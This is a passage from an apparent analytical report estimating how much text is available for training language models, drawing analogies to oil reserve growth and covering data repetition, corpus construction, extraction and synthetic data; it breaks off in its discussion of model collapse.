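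Kim and colleagues measured the benefit by how much more text a baseline would need to match their results. The baseline was an ordinary training recipe with the best number of epochs and the best model size for 200 million tokens of web text. With strong weight decay, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the baseline would have done with 2.09 times as much text. They then trained five such models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions (ensembling). The models' errors partly cancelled out, which raised the figure to 3.75 times. Extending the trends to infinitely many, infinitely large models, which no one can train, they estimate a limit of 5.17 times.

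The baseline already repeats its text, so these savings come on top of the repetition multiplier. They looked stable as the amount of text rose to 1.6 billion tokens, but 10 trillion tokens is more than 6,000 times that amount.

This method takes an enormous amount of computing power. Kim and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, a ratio of seven parameters per token. At the same ratio, 10 trillion tokens would call for a model of 70 trillion parameters. Training it for eight epochs, as they did at the smaller size, would take about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, some 900 times as many as training the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The ensemble would need five such models. A smaller model can learn from the ensemble's output and keep most of the gain while taking less computing power to run, but the ensemble must still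 be trained first.

Kim and colleagues report a 17.5-fold data saving in a more practical setting, where they gave an existing 3-billion-parameter model extra training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because about half of the improvement on 4 billion tokens came from smaller training batches and repetition, which the single model did not have.

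Later work has made these methods more dependable. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) worked out how to adjust weight decay and the learning rate (the size of each training step) as models grow. Using 100 million tokens and models of up to 398 million parameters, they reached a perplexity 14% lower than an earlier recipe based on the law of Lovelace and colleagues. Their loss also kept falling past the budget at which the earlier recipe's loss began to rise.

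They also give a rule of thumb that ensembling becomes worthwhile at about 14,000 × U^1.9 operations for U tokens. For 10 trillion tokens, that is 7 × 10²⁸ operations, nearly 2,000 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. The rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor at that scale. Still, it suggests that ensembling will become worthwhile for small languages and specialist subjects long before it does for the whole web.

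### Diffusion language models

In 2025, two groups reported much larger savings from a different kind of model. A diffusion language model trains on passages with randomly selected tokens hidden, and it predicts those tokens from the text before and after them. The selection changes with every pass, so the model gets a different prediction task each time.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 100 diffusion models with 100 ordinary autoregressive ones. The models had 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters and were trained on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. Fitting the repetition law to the diffusion models gave an R* of about 500, against the 15 that Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated for ordinary models. On 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model trained for 500 epochs and the best ordinary one for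 50. Taken literally, an R* of 500 would make 10 trillion tokens equivalent to as many as 5,010 trillion, almost ten times all the text on the indexed web.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a more modest figure in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters did about as well on 0.5 billion unique tokens as an ordinary model did on 1.5 billion, a threefold reduction in data. In their largest test, they trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one.

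Both groups gave the ordinary models little protection against overfitting. Prabhudesai and colleagues, for example, used the customary weight decay of 0.1. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with stronger weight decay for both kinds of model. At 257 million parameters, the ordinary model's loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42 and the diffusion model's from 3.60 to 3.48. Diffusion's advantage disappeared, though the two losses aren't exactly comparable because the diffusion figure is an upper limit. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, attributing most of the benefit to the random hiding of tokens, which developers can add to ordinary training.

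Xu and colleagues found that hiding random tokens in an ordinary model's training text, on top of strong weight decay, helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to ordinary models couldn't close the gap, but the later comparisons are more convincing because they used tuned weight decay.

| Method | Largest model behind the figure | Unique tokens | Saving in text |
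|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 1.4 billion parameters | 200 million | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble | Five models of 1.4 billion | 200 million | 3.75 times |
| Hidden tokens, added to strong weight decay | 1.4 billion parameters | 200–400 million | 1.3 times |
| Diffusion, compared with weak weight decay | 1 billion parameters | 500 million | 3 times |

The methods overlap, so an estimator can't multiply their savings together. No one has shown that the savings hold at the scale of a leading model. The largest controlled test of four passes is still the 2023 one, which used 44 billion unique tokens, around a thousandth of the usable web. Meta's Galactica, with 120 billion parameters, kept improving through 4.25 passes, but Meta didn't train a version on fresh text for comparison. If the full 3.75-fold saving carried over, it would postpone exhaustion by about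 a year and a half at the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year.

### A recovery factor above 100%

An oil field's recovery factor can't exceed 100%, because each barrel comes out of the ground once, but the factor for text can, because a model can train on the same text repeatedly. At the top of the ranges that Villalobos and colleagues use, a kept share of 40% and a multiplier of 5 give a recovery factor of 200%. As a share of the unique tokens that survive cleaning, the effective total exceeds 100% in almost any sensible training run and reaches 280% to 370% after four passes.

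A recovery factor of 300% means that training on fresh text would have needed three times as much text to reach the same loss. The developer still has only the original text. If the only collection of texts in a language never mentions a law or a disease, repeating it forty times won't teach a model about either. Raising an oil field's recovery factor yields more barrels to sell, which any refinery can use, but the extra effective tokens apply only to one model and one way of training it.

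A reserve statement should give its quantities in unique tokens. A developer can report the multiplier beside them, along with the model's size, the number of epochs and the training method, because a change in any of these can move the multiplier from above three to below one even when the stock of text stays the same.

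## Reserve growth in oil fields and in text

A company's estimate of what an oil field will yield usually rises as the field ages. By 1968 the Midway-Sunset field in California had produced about 1 billion barrels, and its estimated ultimate recovery was 1.2 billion. Production passed that figure within eight years, and by 1996 the estimate had reached 2.8 billion.

Analysts call such increases reserve growth. Thompson and colleagues point out that the name is slightly misleading, because it refers to growth in the estimated ultimate recovery, which includes oil already produced. A field can therefore show reserve growth while the oil left in it declines.

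Published collections of web text have grown too, from about 0.16 trillion tokens in 2019 to more than 18 trillion in 2025. Oil forecasters allow for future reserve growth with a formula based on past revisions. A similar formula for text would raise the estimated stock in a forecast of when text will run out, but it would mislead if the past increases came mainly from changes in how people count text.

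### Why estimates rise

Geological knowledge raises the estimate of the oil in place. New wells may show that a reservoir extends further than expected, or may find another above or below it. Better technology raises the recovery factor. Definitional changes, such as new reporting rules or a new operator's habits, alter the reported figure but not the oil in the ground or anyone's ability to extract it.

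Cautious reporting alone can make reported reserves grow, because proved estimates are deliberately low and should usually rise as engineers learn more. Proved-plus-probable (2P) estimates also tend to rise, although they should fall about as often as they rise. Thompson and colleagues quote the resource analyst L. J. Drew, who wrote that oil companies keep three sets of books, all of which grow over time: an optimistic one for senior managers and shareholders, a conservative one for banks and a middling one for their own engineers.

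Growth can also be hard to distinguish from discovery. If a company finds a second pool near a known field, analysts may count it as part of that field or as a new one, depending on how they define a field and which pool the company drilled first.

### How much oil fields have grown

Reserve growth accounted for 89% of additions to US proved reserves between 1978 and 1990. *Reserve growth of the world's giant oil fields* (Klett and Schmoker, 2005) examined 186 giant fields outside the US and Canada that were discovered before 1981. The combined estimate for these fields rose by 26%, from 617 billion barrels in 1981 to 777 billion in 1996. Three-quarters of the increase appeared between 1986 and 1991, and fields in OPEC countries accounted for 118 billion of the 160 billion barrels added. Outsiders can rarely check those countries' figures, and some governments may have deliberately overstated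 their reserves.

Official British data are easier to check. Estimates for the largest UK offshore fields rose by about 50% on average over 27 years, and none fell. Estimates for fields of less than 500 million barrels rose by only 20% on average, and fell for many of these smaller fields discovered since 1980.

A few fields supply most of the growth. Cook (2013), in *Reserve Growth of Oil and Gas Fields*, studied about 8,300 US oil fields discovered before 1982. Between 1982 and 2006, 256 of them, or 3.1%, accounted for 75% of gross growth (growth before subtracting the fields that shrank). In many of these, such as Midway-Sunset, operators added reserves almost as fast as they produced oil. Companies had first developed such fields before modern methods existed, so there was still a lot of oil for those methods to recover. Newer fields may have less room to grow. Growth in Gulf of Mexico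 gas fields slowed after 1987, as companies adopted three-dimensional seismic surveys and made better first estimates.

### How a growth function works

Analysts use a growth function to turn past revisions into a forecast. For each age, they take all the fields that reached that age during the period their data covers, and divide the fields' combined estimate at that age by their combined estimate a year earlier.

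Verma (2003), in *Modified Arrington Method for Calculating Reserve Growth*, did this for US oil fields, using estimates made between 1977 and 1996. In the year of discovery, the fields had a combined estimate of 1,167 million barrels. A year later the estimate for the same fields was 2,310 million, so the first annual growth factor is 1.98. The second is 1.16. Multiplying the annual factors together gives a cumulative factor, which is the average field's size at a given age as a multiple of its first estimate. Verma fitted a curve to these cumulative factors:

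cumulative growth factor = 1.75752 × age^0.3005

Age is the number of years since discovery, up to 95. The factor is 3.51 at 10 years, 5.32 at 40 and 6.9 at 95. Suppose that a field discovered ten years ago has an estimated ultimate recovery of 100 million barrels. The forecast for 30 years from now is:

100 million × 5.32 ÷ 3.51 = about 152 million barrels

The function can fail badly for a single field. Midway-Sunset was 56 years old in 1968, so the function implies a 13% rise in the field's estimate by 1996, but the estimate rose by 133%. J. R. Arrington, who devised the original method in 1960, warned against applying it to individual fields.

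One field can distort the result even for a large group. Because the annual factors are multiplied together, an error in one affects every later age. Cook found that removing a single field from one year's calculation shifted the rest of the curve. The US Geological Survey (USGS) has since developed a method that assesses growth in individual accumulations, concentrating on those likely to grow most (*U.S. Geological Survey assessment of reserve growth outside of the United States*, 2015).

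### Growth forecasts and outcomes

The USGS used growth functions in its 1995 assessment of US oil and gas. Attanasi, Mast and Root, who worked at the agency, later compared the forecast for 1992 to 1996 with the outcome in the 48 contiguous states, excluding federal waters. Oil growth was 33% below the forecast and gas growth was 25% above it. Oil prices had stayed well below their 1991 level while gas prices had mostly been higher, and the functions do not include price.

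Verma tested the revised method on the same five years, fitting the function only to data up to 1991. The revised method predicted 5.1 billion barrels of oil growth and the older function predicted 6.3 billion. Actual growth was 4.5 billion.

In 2000 the USGS forecast that reserves in known oil fields outside the US would grow by 612 billion barrels over 30 years. It applied a US growth function to all of these fields because it had too little data to derive separate ones. After eight years, or 27% of the period, about 28% of the forecast growth had occurred, according to *An evaluation of the U.S. Geological Survey World Petroleum Assessment 2000* (2005). New discoveries had reached only 11% of the forecast amount.

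Part of the close match on growth may come from changes to the database. Another analysis of the same period, which Thompson and colleagues cite, found 465 billion barrels of apparent growth worldwide but attributed only 175 billion to ordinary reserve growth and the rest to new and revised data. Some of the revisions may have added fields that earlier editions of the database had left out.

Critics such as Jean Laherrère objected to applying the US growth function to fields abroad. US companies report cautious proved figures under SEC rules, and that caution could account for much of the later growth in US fields. Most of the foreign estimates were 2P, meaning they already included probable reserves, so they should grow less.

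The giant fields are the best evidence against this objection. Their reserve estimates were 2P, yet the estimates grew faster than the US functions predicted. Thompson and colleagues conclude that reserve growth is real and that cautious reporting is not its main cause. The British figures support this conclusion, but the evidence is weaker for the world as a whole because the countries with the largest reserves have the least reliable data.

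### Text corpora from Common Crawl

Common Crawl's archive is the closest equivalent in text to an old oil field, since developers have been extracting text from it for years and keep getting more. The table lists the main results by publication date. The unique-token figures come from Su and colleagues, and FineWeb's totals come from *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's description of the dataset it made. The RedPajama-v2 figure is from *UltraX* (2026), and the Ultra-FineWeb figure is from *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026).

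| Published | Corpus | Language | Tokens (trillions) | Unique tokens, where estimated (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | C4 | English | 0.16 | – |
| 2023 | RefinedWeb | English | 5 | – |
| 2023 | RedPajama-v2 | Five languages | 30 | – |
| April 2024 | FineWeb, first version | English | 15 | – |
| 2024 | FineWeb-Edu | English | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 2024 | DCLM | English | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| December 2024 | Nemotron-CC, original text only | English | 4.4 | 4.4 |
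| 2025 | Ultra-FineWeb | English and Chinese | 1.1 | – |
| July 2025 | FineWeb, version 1.4 | English | 18.3 | – |

These totals measure different things. RedPajama-v2 includes both low- and high-quality text, while FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are strictly filtered. FineWeb's total is more than three times Nemotron-CC's, largely because Hugging Face removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. The company had planned to remove them across the whole dataset, but its test models did better when each crawl was deduplicated separately. FineWeb's published total of 18.5 trillion tokens is also too high because it counts the October 2021 crawl twice.

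Some newer corpora contain little new text. Ultra-FineWeb is a selection from FineWeb and its Chinese counterpart, and the 3.9-trillion-token OLMo-Mix-1124 consists largely of DCLM. Hugging Face's *FineWeb2* (2025), by contrast, covers languages other than English and contains almost 3 trillion words that FineWeb's language filter would have rejected.

### Backdating revisions

Oil databases date revisions in two ways. If a company discovered a field of 100 million barrels in 1970 and raised the estimate to 150 million in 2000, BP's *Statistical Review* would record the extra 50 million barrels in 2000, when they became available as reserves. IHS Energy's commercial database would backdate them to 1970, because the oil belongs to a field discovered then. Backdating shows more accurately how much oil explorers found each year. Without it, upward revisions to old fields can hide a decline in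 new discoveries.

A list of corpora by publication date follows BP's method. Hugging Face also reports how many FineWeb tokens came from each crawl, so the tokens can be backdated to the year Common Crawl collected the pages. The table compares the results, in trillions of tokens.

| Date | Largest filtered English corpus published by then | FineWeb tokens, backdated to the crawl |
|---|---|---|
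| End of 2019 | 0.16 | 9.9 |
| End of 2023 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Mid-2025 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

The stock grew more than a hundredfold in under six years if text is dated by when the dataset was published, but by 85%, or about 12% a year, if it is backdated to when it entered the archive. More than half of FineWeb's text was already in the archive when C4 appeared. Even the backdated growth is too high, because FineWeb can count the same page again each time the crawler returns to it.

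C4 was small because it used only one crawl, from April 2019. FineWeb contains 155 billion tokens from that crawl, compared with C4's 156 billion, although the two counts use different tokenizers. Nearly all the difference in size therefore comes from FineWeb's use of more crawls. A forecaster who extrapolated from the datasets' publication dates would mistake the use of more crawls for growth of the web.

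### How much new crawling adds

Between April 2024 and July 2025, Hugging Face added fifteen crawls with about 2.6 trillion tokens to FineWeb. Much of this text was probably already in FineWeb. In June 2026, only 23% of the pages Common Crawl (2026) collected were at addresses it had never visited, and in August 33% were. If similar shares applied to the fifteen crawls, they added 0.6 to 0.9 trillion tokens from new addresses.

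The yield per crawl has also fallen. FineWeb contains an average of 242 billion tokens per crawl for 2023 and 176 billion per crawl for the first half of 2025.

Common Crawl could collect more from sites it already visits, much as an oil company drills extra wells between existing ones. Ostendorff (2026, *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*) found almost no correlation (−0.08) between the share of each site that the crawler fetched in early 2024 and the share of its fetched pages that passed a quality filter. This is unsurprising, since Common Crawl set out to sample the web broadly, not to supply AI developers.

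The crawl missed 58 million good pages at known addresses, if the pages it skipped were as good as those it fetched from the same sites. At 1,000 tokens a page, that is 58 billion tokens, more than a quarter of what FineWeb contains from the same crawl. About 62% of the missed pages were on 6.5% of the sites. News publishers, which often block AI crawlers, and scholarly repositories were prominent among the sites with missed pages.

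Ostendorff also simulated a crawler that samples three pages from each site and then fetches the rest from the sites with the best samples. On a small budget, it collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as a crawler that treated all sites equally. The simulation used pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on the live web.

A similar shortfall in each of 100 crawls would total about 6 trillion tokens. Ostendorff offers this figure only as an illustration, because it ignores duplicates. The real total could be far smaller, since a crawler that misses pages one month may well miss the same pages the next.

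### Better extraction and looser thresholds

Developers can also get more text from crawls they already have by improving the software that extracts text from web pages or by accepting lower-quality pages. Published gains often combine the two. Su and colleagues raised the number of highly rated tokens from 80 billion to 104 billion by switching extractors from Trafilatura to jusText, and to 127 billion by also dropping the usual quality rules. Each change supplied about half of the increase.

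Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) obtained a larger gain in *Beyond a Single Extractor* by running three extractors on the same pages. They filtered the three outputs identically, and 61% of the pages that survived did so with only one extractor. Combining the results gave up to 71% more tokens than using only resiliparse, DCLM's extractor. To test the quality of the text, they trained 7-billion-parameter models on 276 billion tokens from each version.

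| Extraction and filtering | Tokens available (billions) | Average on a broad set of tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extractor, top 11% of pages | 386 | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| One extractor, top 15% | 540 | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| One extractor, top 18% | 650 | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| Three extractors, top 11% from each | 565 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Three extractors, top 11% from one and 15% from the others | 662 | 47.6 | 50.8 |

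The 71% gain in the last row comes from a test where two of the three extractors had a looser threshold. With the same threshold for all three, the gain was 46%. Some of that was duplication, because different extractors can preserve different copies of the same text. In a smaller test with equal thresholds, a second round of deduplication reduced the gain from 47% to 37%. The 37% figure is a better measure of what extraction alone contributed.

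Loosening the threshold for a single extractor produced nearly as many tokens as the largest combination of extractors, but it lowered the MMLU score by 5.5 points, compared with 2.1 points for the combination. Using more extractors is therefore the better way to expand the corpus.

Better extraction can also improve text that older corpora already include, a gain that a token count would not measure. JusText usually deletes tables, while resiliparse keeps them. When Li and colleagues mixed pages containing tables into the training text, a model averaged 11.9% on questions about tables if resiliparse had extracted the pages and 1.6% if jusText had. *Dripper* (2025) reports that models performed better when trained on text extracted by a small language model than on text extracted by Trafilatura.

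Loosening a quality threshold sometimes adds text without lowering a model's test scores. A second version of FineWeb-Edu accepts pages with a lower educational score and contains 1.1 trillion unique tokens, compared with 0.2 trillion in the stricter version. Su and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on each version, and both models averaged 53.2 on ten tests. The runs were short, at 1 trillion tokens, but the result suggests that most of the rejected text was usable. An estimator can count such an increase as real growth if a training test supports it, and otherwise as a change in definition.

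### PDFs, scanned books and speech

Most web corpora contain only ordinary web pages, although Common Crawl also collects PDFs. Columns, tables and scanned pages make PDFs harder to convert into clean text. In 2025 Hugging Face released FinePDFs, a dataset of about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million PDFs in many languages. Common Crawl had cut off many of the longer files, so Hugging Face had to download them again. Backdating would assign most of this text to the years when the crawler first found the PDFs.

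Other developers now process PDFs for their own models. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline built around a model that reads page images and specialises in Korean. Such tools could be particularly useful in languages with little web text.

Scanned books add less. Institutional Books, which a Harvard team released in 2025, contains 242 billion tokens from about 983,000 public-domain volumes in Harvard's library. Google began scanning the library's books in 2006, so the team mainly had to recover and clean existing scans. The collection equals about 0.25% of the 100 trillion usable tokens estimated for the indexed web.

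Speech is potentially a much larger source. At 150 words a minute, an hour of continuous speech contains about 11,250 tokens. People upload roughly 263 million hours of video to YouTube each year, which at that rate would contain at most about 3 trillion tokens. The real figure must be much lower, because many videos contain music, silence or repeated material. In 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. At the same rate, a million hours would supply about 11 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what an average crawl adds to FineWeb.

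### Why text does not yet have a growth function

Verma had twenty annual estimates for US oil fields, all reported under the same rules. For text there are about ten corpora, whose makers used different filters, languages and ways of counting duplicates. FineWeb has several versions made by much the same method, but they span only fifteen months.

FineWeb's largest revision to existing crawls came in January 2025, when Hugging Face fixed a fault that had left documents out of nine crawls. The fix added about 400 billion tokens, increasing those crawls by about a third to 1,593 billion. Applying a growth function would mean treating this correction of a software fault as a pattern likely to recur. The same release also removed some sites after a legal demand, a downward revision unrelated to the quality of the text.

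A longer series would help, but a crawl's age would still be a poor guide to its growth. Older oil fields have usually had more drilling, so a field's age roughly measures the effort companies have put into it. But a developer can apply a better extractor to crawls from 2013 and 2025 in the same week, so a crawl's age doesn't measure effort in the same way. Pages that the crawler missed in 2013 may also have disappeared, whereas oil that the first wells missed is still in the rock.

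A better approach would be to process the same set of crawls each year with the best pipeline available, count tokens and duplicates the same way every time, and train a model to check that the additional text is as useful as the old. The experiments by Su and colleagues and Li and colleagues come close to a single round of this. They suggest that better extraction adds roughly 30% to 40%, although they started from different pipelines.

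An estimate can reasonably include one increase of that size for an English corpus made with a single extractor, but there is no basis for repeating it every year. If the whole usable stock rose by 35% while the largest training dataset kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the stock would last about four months longer.

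## Synthetic data and data made to order

Better extraction software can only recover text that people have already written. Developers can also pay people to produce new training text or have a model write it, in which case it is called synthetic data. Nobody can measure these sources in advance, because their size depends on how much developers choose to make.

DatologyAI, which prepares training data for AI developers, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity Large model, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). That is more than half the size of Llama 3's dataset, but about 6.5 trillion of those tokens restate web pages that are already included in an estimate of the web.

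Developers make synthetic text in three main ways. A model can rephrase an existing document. A strong model can write text from what it has learned, and training another model on that text amounts to copying the stronger model. Or a model can attempt problems in mathematics, programming or games while software checks its answers. The information comes from a different source in each case, so an estimator needs a separate rule for each.

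### Rephrasing existing text

Su and colleagues made the rephrased part of Nemotron-CC with a 12-billion-parameter model. They first split each page into segments, because the model dropped details when it rewrote long passages. They had it rewrite low-quality pages once, in the style of Wikipedia, which turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. For high-quality pages, they used five prompts to produce a Wikipedia-style version, questions and answers, a condensed passage, an extract of the useful knowledge and a list of facts. The five outputs turned 451 billion tokens into 1,537 billion, or 3.4 for each original token.

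Su and colleagues tested whether rewriting beats repetition by training two models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. The first was trained on eight passes over the high-quality pages. The second was trained on four passes, with rewritten versions of the pages in place of the other four. The second model averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.8 for the first. The difference is small partly because the fifth to eighth passes, which the second model skipped, are still worth about 70% as much as fresh text under the repetition law.

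Rewriting the low-quality pages raised the average from 52.5 to 54.0, but the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues suspect that the rewriting introduced errors. They didn't check the rewritten text for accuracy.

*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reports a more direct comparison. Moonshot trained an early version of its Kimi K2 model on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

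| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

In every case, the model trained on each passage ten times. A single rewrite accounted for 3.6 points of the 5.2-point gain, and the other nine added only 1.6. Moonshot rewrote its other large collections at most twice.

DatologyAI reports larger gains in *BeyondWeb* (2025). It trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 14 tests. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of unrepeated web text scored 46.2%, and one trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens scored 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with continuations that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B generated from the documents brought the score back to 46.2%, and replacing it with DatologyAI's own rewrites raised the score to 50.4%.

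DatologyAI, which sells synthetic data, concludes that good synthetic data can break through the "data wall". In its tests, text written as questions and explanations did better than other forms. In another experiment, a mix of good and poor web pages scored 45.6%. Rewriting the poor pages raised the score to 48.6%, but replacing them with rewrites of the good pages raised it to 49.2%, even though the second mix drew on fewer sources. On these tests, the form of the text mattered more than the number of source pages.

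Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, measured loss on human-written text instead of test scores. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on the raw crawl. With a large training budget, a mix of one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text reached the same loss with a fifth to a tenth of the tokens. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

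The speed-up probably overstates the benefit for a leading developer. Kang and colleagues used an unfiltered crawl as their baseline, so rewriting may have removed noise that an ordinary filter would have caught. They also found that larger models tolerated a high synthetic share less well. Yandex, the Russian search company, reports in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) that its rewriting methods worked in short runs but needed substantial changes before they helped in full-scale pretraining.

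If rewritten text made up 30% of the mix, the 100 trillion usable tokens of human text on the indexed web would support a total of 143 trillion. That would postpone exhaustion by about five months if demand kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The limit might be higher in a real shortage, because Kang and colleagues had plenty of human text to mix in, while a developer that had run out would be choosing between rewrites and further repetition.

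### What a rewrite adds to its source

The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that rewriting a text cannot increase the information it carries about the world unless the writer brings in information from elsewhere. A program that only rearranged sentences would add no facts, but a language model can add some of what it learned from trillions of other tokens. DatologyAI acknowledges that this may explain why Llama's continuations did as well as fresh text.

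Restating a fact in a different form can still help a model learn it. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA extracted factual statements from Wikipedia, had a model turn them into questions, and added the questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's pretraining. The smaller model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA rose from 40.2% to 50.2%, even though NVIDIA also uses Wikipedia itself as training text.

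Token counts are a poor measure of such gains. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens and the original web documents 1,243. Ten rewrites of an average page would total nearly six times its length, even if they all left out the same details.

Computing power hardly limits the supply of rewrites. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, a third of the cost of training on that token. Producing the rewritten part of Nemotron-CC meant reading about 2.7 trillion tokens and writing 1.9 trillion:

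2 × 12 billion × 4.5 trillion = about 1.1 × 10²³ operations

That is 0.3% of the computing power needed to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. It would cost about $230,000, or 12 cents per million tokens generated, on a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text, so the true cost may be several times higher, but still far below the $21,200 per million tokens implied by the *Bartz* settlement.

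### Copying from a stronger model

A developer can also ask a strong model, called the teacher, to write textbooks, stories or explanations without giving it a document to rewrite. The prompt may contain only a topic or a few keywords. The facts come from the teacher, which learned most of them from human text.

Copying a teacher model can be valuable to a developer that doesn't have the teacher's training data. If the teacher's owner licensed a medical publisher's archive, the teacher may be able to explain much of what the archive contains. The developer copying it gains medical knowledge without the archive, but the AI industry as a whole gains no new medical text.

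DatologyAI tested how much of the benefit comes from the teacher model's knowledge. It compared Cosmopedia, a public collection of 39 million model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories, with summaries of web pages written by a smaller model. Models trained on an even mix of web text and either kind of synthetic text scored about 47% on average, compared with 45.5% for web text alone. Much of Cosmopedia's advantage may come from conveying information in fewer words, which a summary also does.

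The benefit of synthetic text also depends on the quality of the teacher, the model that generates it. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes training small language models on synthetic text and then on a fixed amount of human text. Synthetic text from a good teacher always reduced the loss, and larger amounts reduced it further. Text from a mediocre teacher helped less, and only in larger amounts.

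The French company Pleias went furthest, training its Baguettotron models only on synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) explains that the dataset grew from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The first Baguettotron trained on 200 billion tokens, or 4 million for each article. When asked about people and things outside those articles, a later, larger version declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but the result also indicates that 200 billion synthetic tokens can add little to the range of subjects in their source.

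### Problems with checkable answers

For some tasks, software can judge an answer without a person. A program can compare a number with the known solution, run code against a set of tests or apply the rules of chess. In reinforcement learning, developers use these checks to score a model's attempts and train it to use the successful approaches more often.

The checker identifies which of the model's attempts are right, information that neither the model nor its training text contained. Yandex's model, for example, solved 60.4% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, but 82.9% at least once in eight attempts. So for more than a fifth of the problems, the model could produce a correct program but not reliably. A checker can pick out the correct programs for further training.

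Each check carries little information, however. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result provides on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, the pass-or-fail result of an attempt gives one bit of information on average, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. At 1% or 99%, it gives only 0.08 bits, so the most useful problems are those the model solves about half the time. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens, so the token count greatly overstates how much the model can learn from it.

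Moonshot presented this kind of training as a way around limited data in *Kimi k1.5* (2025). The same month, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions written by people, had raised its R1-Zero model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. By 2026 developers had extended the method well beyond mathematics. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in a mix of environments covering reasoning, programming, safety, chat and tool use. It also trained more than ten specialist models for the main model to learn from, combining checked practice with copying.

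Checks work less well for tasks without a clear right answer. For these, Moonshot had Kimi K2 grade its own work against written criteria, but a model's grade for its own essay is much weaker evidence than a passed test. A checker also can't supply missing facts about the world, such as what happened at a town council meeting.

### How much synthetic text developers use

Among models described in 2026, the Baguettotron family has the largest disclosed share of synthetic training data, 100%, but its models are small. The highest share for a large general-purpose model appears to be about 40%, for Trinity Large. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, sampled proportionally from a mix of 20 trillion that DatologyAI prepared. The 40% assumes that all 8 trillion synthetic tokens went into the mix, which Arcee doesn't state.

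| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | 10 | 55% |
| First Baguettotron | 2025 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 | About 40% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 | 0% |

The figures for the 2024 and 2025 models come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public table of developers' disclosures. It lists most models' synthetic shares as undisclosed or still to be determined. NVIDIA says that filtered and synthetic web text together made up 49% of the first phase of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining and 38% of the second, but does not give the synthetic share separately. A speaker from the coding-model company Poolside told AI Engineer that synthetic text made up 13% of the pretraining mix for its XS.2 model.

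Microsoft AI (2026) chose not to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1 on synthetic text. Its 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-made data amount to nearly a third of the estimated usable web, so a large developer can still do without synthetic pretraining text. Bouchard points out in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* that Microsoft still used synthetic environments in later reinforcement learning and trained the model on its own output.

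### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024). The paper describes a series of language models, each trained on text written by the one before. Over the generations, the models lost the rare parts of the original distribution, and their output became narrower and less accurate, an effect the paper calls model collapse.

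It can happen even if every model reproduces its training text's frequencies perfectly. Suppose that a fact appears in one of a million documents, and the trained model then writes a million documents of its own. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 = about 37%

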